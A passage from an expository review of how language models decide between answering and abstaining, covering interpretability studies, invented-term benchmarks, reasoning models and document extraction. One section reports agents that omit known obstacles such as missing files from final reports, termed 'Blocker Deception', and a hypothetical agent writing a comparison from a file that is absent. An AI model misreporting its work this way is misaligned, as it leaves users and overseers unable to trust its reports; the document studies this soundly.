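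Late layers can also make a model abstain when it should answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) finds that offering "Unknown" as an option can override a correct answer still present in the middle layers.

To test whether the late correction is too weak, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of each group of components and counted the errors.

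| Change to the model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components tripled | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components tripled | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying either group of components threefold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, as expected. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components a thousandfold nearly eliminates false abstentions, but when the abstention-promoting components are amplified by the same factor, the models still answer about 26% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers conclude that the abstention signal is too weak to guarantee an abstention by itself.

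The extreme result may have a simpler explanation. Amplification on that scale outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and all but 17 tokens count as answering, so a model in that distorted state would probably appear to answer regardless of what the amplified components normally do. The results at three times the normal strength are better evidence.

Removing components gave less consistent results. When the researchers removed the commitment-promoting group, 31.7% of all questions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way, the opposite of the expected effect. The AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.069 when they removed random components, so this group helps separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Removing the abstention-promoting group moved six models towards answering on balance, but four towards abstaining. The experiments are good evidence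 that a small part of the network accounts for much of the decision, but weaker evidence that its components divide cleanly into those that promote answering and those that promote abstaining.

### A classifier that reads the circuit

If the separate contributions contain more information than their sum, a program that reads them individually should make better decisions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the contributions of each model's circuit (16 to 64 numbers per question) and some summary statistics. The network estimates the probability that the question is answerable, and the system abstains when that probability falls below a threshold.

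The classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 81.4% of test questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone. The same network trained on random components outside the circuit did only about as well as the margin, so the choice of components matters. A linear classifier on the circuit beat the margin by 10.6 points, so most of the benefit comes from reading the contributions separately. The classifier also beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two question sets it had not trained on, in tests that included models of 27 and 35 billion parameters.

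False abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, a 2.5-fold cut. Fabrication fell much less. The paper's accuracy and recall figures imply the following rates if half the test questions in each set were answerable:

| Question set | Unanswerable questions answered, margin alone | With the classifier | Answerable questions declined, margin alone | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
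| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| Average | 30% | 25% | 32% | 13% |

The reduction in fabrication comes almost entirely from KUQ, and fabrication more than doubled on MuSiQue. KUQ is also the easiest set to sort by superficial clues. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that a classifier given only the words of the questions separates KUQ's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.94, because the two kinds come from different sources. On SQuAD 2.0, the set most like the librarian's problem, the fabrication rate fell by only three points. A stricter threshold would reduce it further but cause more false abstentions.

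The classifier can abstain on a question that the model answers, as in one example from SQuAD 2.0. A passage about a Scottish election says that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and the question asks whose key figures returned to parliament. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's did not return. The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, which clearly favoured abstaining, but the rest of the network outweighed them and left a margin of about +1.4 in favour of answering. The classifier put the chance that the question was answerable at 17% and abstained. The model seems to have detected a problem and answered anyway, although its reply reasonably corrects the question and a human reader might not call it an error.

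### Familiar and unfamiliar names

When a question names a person or a work, whether a model answers or abstains depends partly on whether the name is familiar to it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They treated a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then examined the models' internal states with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each state as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection.

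Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated a known-name feature, while the invented "Turquoise Submarine" activated an unknown-name one. The same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of name, most clearly in the middle layers.

Adding the unknown-name feature to Gemma 2 2B's internal state made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to make up details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-name feature also made later attention heads attend less to the name, including some that normally retrieve facts about it. The interventions were strong,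 about twice the size of the internal state they changed, so the experiments show what the features can do more than how much they do in ordinary use.

The features came from the base version of Gemma, which had only been pretrained, yet they controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training apparently used a distinction the model had already learned.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable replacement for parts of the model, followed the connections between its features, and tested the result by changing those features in Claude itself. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it had no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply, and they appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant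 something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, evidently because of his name, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude declined without any intervention.

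The same misfire could explain why models in HalluHard abstained less often when asked about obscure real works than about invented ones, though recognising that a work exists is different from knowing anything about it.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Their account also differs from the commit-abstain circuit in the ten open models. In Claude, abstaining is the default and familiarity turns it off, whereas in the open models the lean towards an answer builds up first and the correction comes late. The two studies used different models, questions and measurements, so both descriptions could be right.

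Errors about familiar subjects are particularly hard to detect from a model's internal states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears with Chicago in training text, so the model associates the two strongly. The researchers sorted 8,787 wrong answers from LLaMA-3-8B by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as based on an association with the name.

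Inside the model, the 1,406 association errors looked much like correct recall. Detectors separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. Training the model to refuse worked on 33% of the association errors and 82% of the others. The internal signal seems to show whether the model is retrieving something about the subject, not whether what it retrieves is right. However, all these questions had correct answers. A publication date missing from a document is a different case, and a familiar name may have little to do with it.

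### Reading a signal and using it

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same gap between internal signals and behaviour in models that write out their reasoning before answering, and *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports it in models that answer questions about images. The second study narrowed the gap by converting the signal into an explicit choice between answering and abstaining before the model writes its response.

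A model's confidence in its answer is a poor indicator of whether the question is answerable. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) compared questions that five small models answered correctly, questions they answered wrongly and questions with no answer. The probability of the generated answer separated correct answers from wrong ones, but hardly separated wrong answers from attempts at unanswerable questions. As a test of answerability, this probability had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, while a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state) scored 0.97 to 0.99.

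Much of that near-perfect score came from the wording of the SelfAware questions. The unanswerable ones are often philosophical, and a classifier given only the words of the questions scored 0.87. Wagner repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit users, some of which rest on a false premise. On CREPE, the words-only classifier scored 0.59 and the probe about 0.7. A signal remains once the obvious verbal clues are gone, but it is much weaker.

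Even a weak signal can help decide when to intervene. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones. When it got that instruction only for questions the probe flagged, it objected to 42% and 14%. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the share of objections that are correct rises from about 56% to 75%, but the model now leaves more than half of the false premises unchallenged.

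How well a probe works also depends on the kind of question it was trained on. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on six models and found that the probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems with missing information (AUROC 0.77 to 0.97) and between two sets of passages without the answer (0.77 to 0.90). Between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0, the scores ranged from 0.38, worse than chance, to 0.94, depending on the model and layer. The study did not alter the signals the probes read, so it can't show whether the models use those signals.

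In four of the models, the researchers used a probe to decide when to abstain, always testing it on a kind of question it had not been trained on. The probe raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 percentage points over the unaided model, but a one-line instruction to abstain beat the probe by 5 to 9 points. The probe's cutoff was the problem. In the two models the researchers examined more closely, it made the models abstain on 94–99% of the mathematics problems, half of which had solutions, and on none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions.

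## Questions about things that do not exist

The wording of a question also affects whether a model abstains. "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike take place?" includes the assumption that there was a strike, which linguists call a presupposition. Someone who answers "in 1926" or "not in 1926" accepts that assumption, so anyone who doubts that the strike happened has to challenge the question instead of answering it. "Was there a Dock Hill miners' strike?" doesn't presuppose a strike and can simply be answered "no". The librarian's request for the groundwater report's DOI also presupposes that the report has one.

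The strike is invented. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) generated 62,411 such terms and names and tested 23 language models on them.

### Making up terms and names

Any specific detail in a model's output about a non-existent thing is fabricated, so this kind of test needs no answer key. The invented names and terms must sound real, however. Jung and Gonen built theirs from pieces of real ones in 17 categories, including medical vocabulary, elections and festivals.

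For technical terms, their program first blends pairs of real words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with blended words or words from other terms, so "nuclear chemistry" can become "entermolecule chemistry". For names of events, works and places, it combines a common pattern such as "Battle for" with a rarer word such as "Wagner". The final set has 36,901 terms, most of them medical, and 25,510 names.

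To check that these things don't exist, the researchers searched for each candidate in Dolma v1.7, a collection of 3.4 billion documents and more than 2.6 trillion tokens from the web, books, academic papers and other sources. They tried four ways of capitalising each candidate and discarded any with an exact match. This removed 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates. They then removed names until no pattern appeared more than 20 times.

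A real thing could still be counted as nonexistent if it is newer than the Dolma collection, which ends in 2023, or if people usually spell it differently. In a sample of 2,260 items, Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search identified 4.6% as existing, and 6.9% had a variant wording that appears in Dolma. Excluding either group changed each model's fabrication rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

Some of the invented terms also have a fairly obvious meaning. "Levamisole dermatitis" does not occur in Dolma, but levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader can guess its meaning. A model counts as fabricating if it states such a guess as fact, but as abstaining if it offers the guess with enough caution. The results for questions about meaning may therefore somewhat overstate how often models fabricate.

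Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged whether each response was an abstention. Jung and Gonen compared its judgments with those of four people on 120 responses and found that it agreed with the people at least as well as they agreed with one another.

### How the question changes the answer

Six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters took the full test, and other models took parts of it. The table gives the share of responses in which the model did not abstain. The first column of figures is the average for the six models, and the other two are for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

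| What the question asks | Six open models | Gemini 3.6 Flash, invented terms | Gemini 3.6 Flash, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it exists | 16.2% | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| What it means or refers to | 33.4% | 41.6% | 30.8% |
| When it happened or began | 22.0% | 14.1% | 14.3% |
| Where it happened or began | 28.7% | 27.1% | 27.7% |

The six models fabricated about twice as often on questions about meaning as on questions about existence. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, raises all the averages because it fabricated on 73.3% of questions overall, compared with 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without Gemma 3, the averages fall to 10.2% for existence and 22.8% for meaning, so the ratio is about the same.

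The gap is wider for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which fabricated a meaning for 41.6% of the terms but wrongly vouched for only 6.3% of them. It must therefore have explained at least 35% of the terms even though it declined to confirm that they existed when asked directly. It had some basis for doubting these terms but did not apply that doubt when asked what they meant. It also did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in seven of the eight combinations of question and item type.

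Presupposition can't be the whole explanation. "When did X begin?" presupposes that X exists just as "What does X mean?" does, yet Llama 3.1 8B fabricated on only 1.4% of date questions, compared with 10.0% of existence questions. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning allow many plausible answers, while questions about dates and places require a specific one. For a subset of the terms, they also asked about etymology, uses and related concepts, which similarly allow many answers, and the models fabricated more on these than on dates and places.

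The scoring may also widen the difference. If a model replies that a term has no particular date of origin, it avoids giving a date but still treats the term as real. The paper counts this as abstention, so a low fabrication rate on date questions doesn't show that the model detected the false presupposition.

Models were also slightly more likely to fabricate when an invented item resembled the real one it came from. The correlation was only 0.21, but it was positive in all seven models the researchers examined. This fits the experiments on Claude and Gemma in which a familiar name made the model more likely to answer.

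### Telling invented things from obscure ones

A model could score well on this benchmark by declining every unfamiliar question. Jung and Gonen therefore asked the same types of question about real things, some common (at least 500 occurrences in Dolma) and some rare (at most 15). Most of the models abstained much more often on invented things than on common ones. However, the three that abstained most on invented things, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common ones, so part of their success may be due to general caution.

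Models responded to invented things much more as they did to rare things than to common ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and item type, the abstention rate for invented things had a correlation of 0.777 with the rate for rare things and 0.306 with the rate for common things. The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare things, for instance by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typing error. In the median model, matching the mix of abstentions for rare things would require reclassifying about 9% of those for invented things, compared with 43% to match the mix for common things.

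Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use invented concepts in place of rare ones, which are hard to test at scale because reliable answers are often unavailable. This also means that a model's abstention is weak evidence that something does not exist. A doctor who asks about a rare disease may get the same "I'm not aware of this condition" as one who asks about an invented disease.

The correlation means that settings with more abstention on invented things also have more abstention on rare things, not that the two rates are equal. It is therefore compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding in HalluHard that models abstain more often on invented works than on obscure real ones.

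Even a response that abstains can contain a fabrication. The researchers read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific factual claims about related things. Eleven of the 23, or 17.2% of all 64, included something false. For example, Qwen 3 8B correctly found no record of a "Delta Air train crash", but then described a Delta plane grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near Atlanta's airport. The paper marks this claim as a hallucination. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but a system that checks only whether a model abstained would miss these errors.

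A model may also swap the invented thing for a real one without mentioning the change. Jung and Gonen give the example of "deathinducing excitation", which a model may replace with the real "death-inducing signaling complex". The answer may then be correct about the real thing, but a user who misses the swap will apply it to the invented one.

### What a web search adds

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that this often helps the models abstain when asked about invented concepts, probably because the search returns no matches, but they did not measure the effect. A search provides evidence from outside the model. Without it, the model must rely mostly on whether a name is familiar, which makes it hard to tell invented things from obscure ones.

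An empty search is less informative in languages with fewer pages online. A search for a real festival in a small language community may return nothing, and the model may then abstain when it should have answered. For a rare English term, the search may return a page or two, enough to show that the thing exists, but the model may still fabricate details because it learned so little about the subject. Some hospitals and security agencies, where a fabrication could do particular harm, can't let a model search the web at all for privacy or safety reasons.

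A web search also cannot settle questions about private material. If the librarian asks about an appendix that the groundwater report does not have, the model can find out that it is missing by checking the PDF, but not by searching the web.

### Larger, specialised and reasoning models

The evidence that more capable models do better at this is uneven. In Jung and Gonen's figures, averaged over the four basic questions and both item types, the fabrication rate for the Qwen 3 family falls steadily from 21.4% at 1.7 billion parameters to 7.0% at 14 billion, then rises to 18.3% at 32 billion. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B was 21.7%, compared with 8.2% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

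Model size makes little difference to other kinds of unanswerable question either. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues compiled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 16, then added four sets of mathematics and science questions with information missing. A question about an invented strike falls under their false-premise category. They split underspecified questions into those where the context lacks a detail and those where the user's intention is unclear.

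Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters abstained on about the same share of these questions. Abstention varied far more with the kind of question. It was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Most of these models date from 2024, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and its Mini and Nano versions on 6,069 robot instructions paired with images, and all three abstained at broadly similar rates.

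Training in a specialist field reduced fabrication in one of the three comparisons in PhantomBench. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B fabricated 47.2% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the general Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral 7B did worse than the general Mistral model on medical terms (76.0% against 66.8%), and so did SaulLM 7B on legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%). A hospital or law firm therefore can't assume that a specialised model will recognise an invented term in its own field.

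Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often do worse. GPT-OSS 20B at its low reasoning setting wrongly confirmed the existence of 4.1% of invented terms, but gave a meaning for 54.8% and a place of origin for 72.7%. PhantomBench includes no version of this model without reasoning training, so other differences between models could explain the high rates.

In a cleaner comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues tested two reasoning models against the ordinary models they were trained from: DeepSeek R1 Distill against Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 against Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average after the reasoning training, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, where such training improves accuracy. The researchers had cut some of these questions down to the final sentence, and the reasoning models often invented the missing details.

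The models' written reasoning often contained doubt that was missing from the final answer, in line with *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. Training rewards may be one reason. Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each training stage. Learning from example answers and from preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced it. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports the same effect after training only on solvable mathematics problems.

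Their measurements depend on a small judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, which matched human labels 88% of the time. The judge's instructions, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces, include whether abstaining was the right response, which could bias its decisions. However, the same judge scored both models in each pair, so such a bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

It is less clear whether longer reasoning makes matters worse. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, higher reasoning settings lowered abstention in GPT-5.4. In PhantomBench, by contrast, GPT-OSS 20B gave a place of origin for 72.7% of invented terms at the low setting and 43.9% at the medium one. However, only about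 a quarter of its medium-setting runs on that question finished within the token limit, and the researchers scored only those. They may have been the runs in which the model was more likely to abstain anyway.

The decline may be reversible. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing false abstentions. *AbstentionOPSD* reports that a single training example can change when a reasoning model abstains, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward improved abstention. However, models that abstain more do not always do so on the right questions. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight recent models, including ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, abstained only about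 five percentage points more often when a multiple-choice list lacked the correct answer than when it included it.

### Missing files in agent work

Instructions can also presuppose something that does not exist. Suppose the librarian asks an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, to compare the groundwater report with the previous edition in the same folder, but the folder contains no previous edition. The agent should report that the file is missing, but it could instead write a comparison based on the current report's remarks about earlier measurements. The comparison would be plausible, and the librarian might never open the folder to check.

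OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes a related failure. In two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, so the problem seems fairly specific to how they report their work.

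OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception" for this behaviour. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card's overview describes the omitted obstacles as "known". If the agent had already encountered the obstacle, better detection of missing files would not fix the problem. The agent needs to include what it found in its final report, just as the reasoning models needed to state their doubts in their final answers.

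Unlike a report with an invented DOI, a report that omits a problem may contain no false statement. If the agent writes "I have prepared the comparison" without mentioning that one of the two files was missing, the librarian will go on assuming that both were there. Checking each sentence against the files might therefore find nothing wrong. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, to address such omissions, which substantially reduced them but did not eliminate them.

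## Extracting fields that the document does not contain

A model asked for the publication date of a groundwater report that doesn't give one gets no error message, unlike an agent that tries to open a missing file. It has to read the whole report before it can conclude that the date is missing and return null, whereas a single passage would be enough to establish a date. The report also contains other dates, such as those of the well measurements, which the model could mistake for the publication date.

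Often the model doesn't receive the full text. Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026), in *From archive to resource*, describe two systems that the drug companies Bayer and Roche built to extract details from old reports of animal studies. Bayer's software sends the model only the passages that seem relevant, while Roche's cuts each report down to its main body. Some errors arose because the software had dropped the title page, which named the test facility, and the model took its answer from another part of the report. Null would have been the correct output for the text the model received, even though the full report named the facility.

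### Where an invented value comes from

An invented value usually has some basis; for example, the model may fill the gap with whatever is typical of such documents. For one animal study whose report did not give the fasting status, the model returned "fasted". The guess was sensible, since 44 of the 56 monkey studies in the paper's analysis used fasted animals, but nothing in the report supported it.

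A model can also draw on outside knowledge. When Roche's system had to name the instrument a laboratory had used to analyse blood, it sometimes named a real instrument that the study had not used. The name probably came from the language model's training data.

Other values come from the right document but describe something else. Some reports list the drugs for anaesthesia and euthanasia together without explaining which is which, and Roche's system repeatedly gave a euthanasia drug as the anaesthetic. *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* (Turner, Appaji and colleagues, 2025) reports similar errors in pilot tests, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mixed up the settings of different brain scans. In the groundwater report, a model could similarly give the date of the last well measurement as the publication date.

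The model may also present an inference as something stated in the document. Roche's system gave Mauritius as the supplier of "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys", although the phrase gives only the animals' origin. Other inferences are valid. If a brain-imaging paper describes a scanned area 256 mm wide with 256 points across it, each point must be 1 mm wide. But that figure would still break the rules set by Turner and colleagues, who wanted only the settings that a paper explicitly gives.

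The people who set up an extraction system can also introduce invented values. Bayer's final prompt for extracting the animals' strain told the model to assume a strain if the report gave none, for example Wistar for rats and beagle for dogs. *MOLE* told models to assume Modern Standard Arabic if a paper did not specify the dialect. Its software also replaces any answer outside a fixed list with the most similar permitted one, and returns random output if the model's response still contains an error after six attempts. A default can be reasonable, but assumed values look the same as documented ones in the finished database.

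### Why a gap is hard to notice

Language models are much better at finding text that doesn't belong in a document than at noticing that text is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, then asked them to list the deleted lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to code, and the two versions together averaged 5,000 tokens. A simple program comparing the two versions could solve the task.

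The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of listed lines that were really missing) and recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed). Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning did best of the 14 models, at 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 69.6%, and GPT-4o scored 42.0%. Results varied widely by type of document. Claude scored 96.0% on the number sequences but only 40.0% on the code, which was still the highest score for code.

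The researchers also tested three of the models on the reverse task, finding inserted lines. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Reasoning improved the detection of deleted lines by only 7.9% and added an average of 8,000 tokens to each response. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do much better.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the model's attention heads are the cause. Each head compares a "query" computed from the current token with a "key" computed from each token it can draw on, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line has no tokens, so it has no keys to match. To test this, they marked each gap with either a row of underlines or the words "missing line" in angle brackets.

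| Model | F1 with no marker | With underlines | With "missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 54.5% | 62.1% |

The two markers raised scores by an average of 35.7% relative to the unmarked version, and the "missing line" marker alone raised them by 41.9%. This fits the hypothesis but does not prove it, because showing where to look would help whatever the mechanism. GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 52.1% with the better marker, so noticing the gaps can't be its only difficulty.

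*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes for errors. Verification confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Markers can't help models find omissions, because placing one correctly requires already knowing what is missing. The best prompt from an automatic search for better instructions had the model go through a list of items. This replaces the search for gaps with checks for whether each item is present.

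An extraction request contains such a list, because it names every field. The model only has to look for a date and find none, whereas in AbsenceBench it would have to work out that a date was missing. That should make extraction easier, although here the model has no complete original to compare with the report. If the attention hypothesis is right, a form with an empty box labelled "Date" should lead to fewer fabrications than running text that never mentions a date, because the label gives the model something to attend to.

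### Nulls, missing keys and invented values

Extraction systems often return their results as JSON, a text format that pairs the name of each field, called a key, with a value. The output can therefore lack a date in two ways. It can contain the key "date" with the value null, or it can leave the key out. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, treat these as separate states, because a null explicitly marks the field as empty and a missing key does not. For the publication date, the possible outcomes are:

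| The report | The output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 2021 | 2021 | Correct value |
| Gives 2021 | 2019 | Wrong value |
| Gives 2021 | Null | False abstention |
| Gives 2021 | No "date" key | Omission |
| Gives no date | Null | Correct abstention |
| Gives no date | 2021 | Fabrication |
| Gives no date | No "date" key | Nothing false, but no record that the date is absent |

Ferguson and colleagues call the fabrication in this table a hallucination. They distinguish it from omission, which loses true information, because a hallucination puts false information into a database.

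Their results show why a program shouldn't assume that a missing key means the document lacks that field. They asked six models from 2025 to extract data from 35 PDFs containing 12,867 values. Only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid JSON that fitted the schema, and none did for the seven financial filings, whose schema had 369 fields. GPT-5 returned no usable output for 22 of the 35 documents. A program that made this assumption would have recorded every field in those 22 documents as absent.

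Document length mattered less than output length. GPT-5 got 86.9% of the fields right in credit agreements that averaged 137 pages, using a schema with only 13 fields. With the providers' own modes for enforcing a schema, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because every provider rejected the résumé schema.

Even an explicit label can obscure whether a field is unreported, negative or inapplicable. Roche's system returns "not reported" for most absent fields, but it records "no" if the report doesn't mention a recovery period for the animals. This rule makes sense for something a report would normally mention, but it records a claim about the study that the report didn't make. Bayer's grading treats "not found" and "not reported" as equivalent, but "not applicable" as a different answer. The groundwater report's date and DOI need the same distinction.

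### How the share of empty fields affects the results

The reliability of a returned value depends on both the model and the share of documents that lack the field. Suppose that when a report contains a date, a model returns the correct date 95% of the time, a wrong date 3% of the time and null 2% of the time. When there is no date, it returns a made-up one 20% of the time. The table shows the results for two collections of 1,000 reports.

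| | 300 reports lack a date | 900 reports lack a date |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dates | 665 | 95 |
| Wrong dates | 21 | 3 |
| Invented dates | 60 | 180 |
| All dates returned | 746 | 278 |
| Share of returned dates that are right | 89% | 34% |
| Nulls returned | 254 | 722 |
| Share of nulls that are right | 94% | 99.7% |

The model behaves the same way in both collections, yet about nine in ten of its dates are right in the first and only about one in three in the second. If *a* is the share of reports without a date, the precision is

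$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95(1-a)}{0.98(1-a) + 0.20a}$$

Precision drops below 50% once about 82% of the reports lack a date. To get precision back to 89% in the second collection, the model would have to invent dates in about 1% of the undated reports instead of 20%. The problem doesn't show up in recall, because the model finds 95% of the existing dates in each collection.

If correct nulls count as well as correct dates, the model handles 90.5% of the first collection correctly and 81.5% of the second. A program that left every date blank would score 30% on the first and 90% on the second. Leaving a field blank scores well when most documents lack that field, which is why the National Library of Finland's blank baseline is hard to beat for fields such as the DOI.

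Bayer's results show the same pattern in practice. Its system used GPT-5.4 to extract 44 fields from 205 reports, with instructions to return null for anything it could not determine. Average precision was 96.2%, but for the method of anaesthesia, which the reports often leave out, precision was 32.5% and recall 55.7%. The average somewhat overstates the model's precision, because for some fields the system gives priority to values already in Bayer's database, but the anaesthesia values came only from the reports. Roche's system, which used GPT-4.1, found almost every anaesthetic named in the reports, but more than a quarter of the ones it returned were wrong.

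Such errors matter because the companies hope to use data from past control animals instead of using new animals, which requires that the animals were kept under comparable conditions. In their data, fasting was associated with 13% lower glucose in monkeys and 41% lower triglycerides (a type of blood fat) in rats. The companies excluded any study whose fasting status was unclear or missing, which they can do only if the system reports the gap. An invented "fasted" would put the study in the wrong group.

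### Small models that seldom leave a field empty

High recall can be a sign that a model is filling in fields it should leave empty. In *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*, Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) split eight US hydropower licensing documents from 2014 to 2017 into 209 overlapping chunks of 1,000 words. They asked seven open models to extract 17 fields from every chunk, including the dam's name, the minimum flow and the stream temperature, and to return null for absent information. Most chunks probably lacked most of the fields, because the details are scattered through each document.

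| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 97.5% | 21.1% |
| Llama 1B | 98.7% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3B | 95.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 49.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 57.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 86.2% | 69.1% |
| Llama 70B | 87.5% | 58.6% |
| Program based on hand-written rules | 79.5% | 41.9% |

About four in five of the values from the three smallest models were wrong. With other prompts, their precision ranged from 15% to 43%, except for one combination of model and prompt that extracted nothing correct. Recall was only 61.6% where precision reached 43%, so no small model had both high recall and even moderate precision.

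Near-perfect recall is surprising for such small models, but the scoring method may explain it. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues count a wrong value against precision but not as a missed value, so a model that fills every field gets 100% recall if at least one value is right. Yoon and colleagues themselves interpret near-perfect recall in small models as a sign of failure.

One possible remedy is to ask whether each field is present before asking for its value. When the researchers tried this, Qwen 32B's precision fell from 69.1% to 2.5%, while its recall rose to 99.4%. Precision also fell below 3% for GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 70B. Since all three models had done much better without the extra question, the problem may be how the check was carried out rather than the idea of checking first.

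Other features of the study make its exact figures uncertain. The reference answers came from another model, GPT-4o mini. Its first set contained too few values for a useful comparison, so the researchers adjusted the instructions. If GPT-4o mini overlooked a value, a model that found it would seem to have invented it. The researchers also cite every model's F1 of zero on two river-flow fields as evidence of hallucination. But if the documents never give those figures, there is no correct value to return, so every model would have an F1 of zero, even one that always returns null.

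### Studies that found few fabrications

In other studies, models left out far more information than they made up. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in May and June 2024 on 36 studies behind a Japanese sepsis guideline. In each session, every model had to extract 504 background details, such as the study design, and 208 figures on outcomes, such as deaths. Two reviewers classified the errors.

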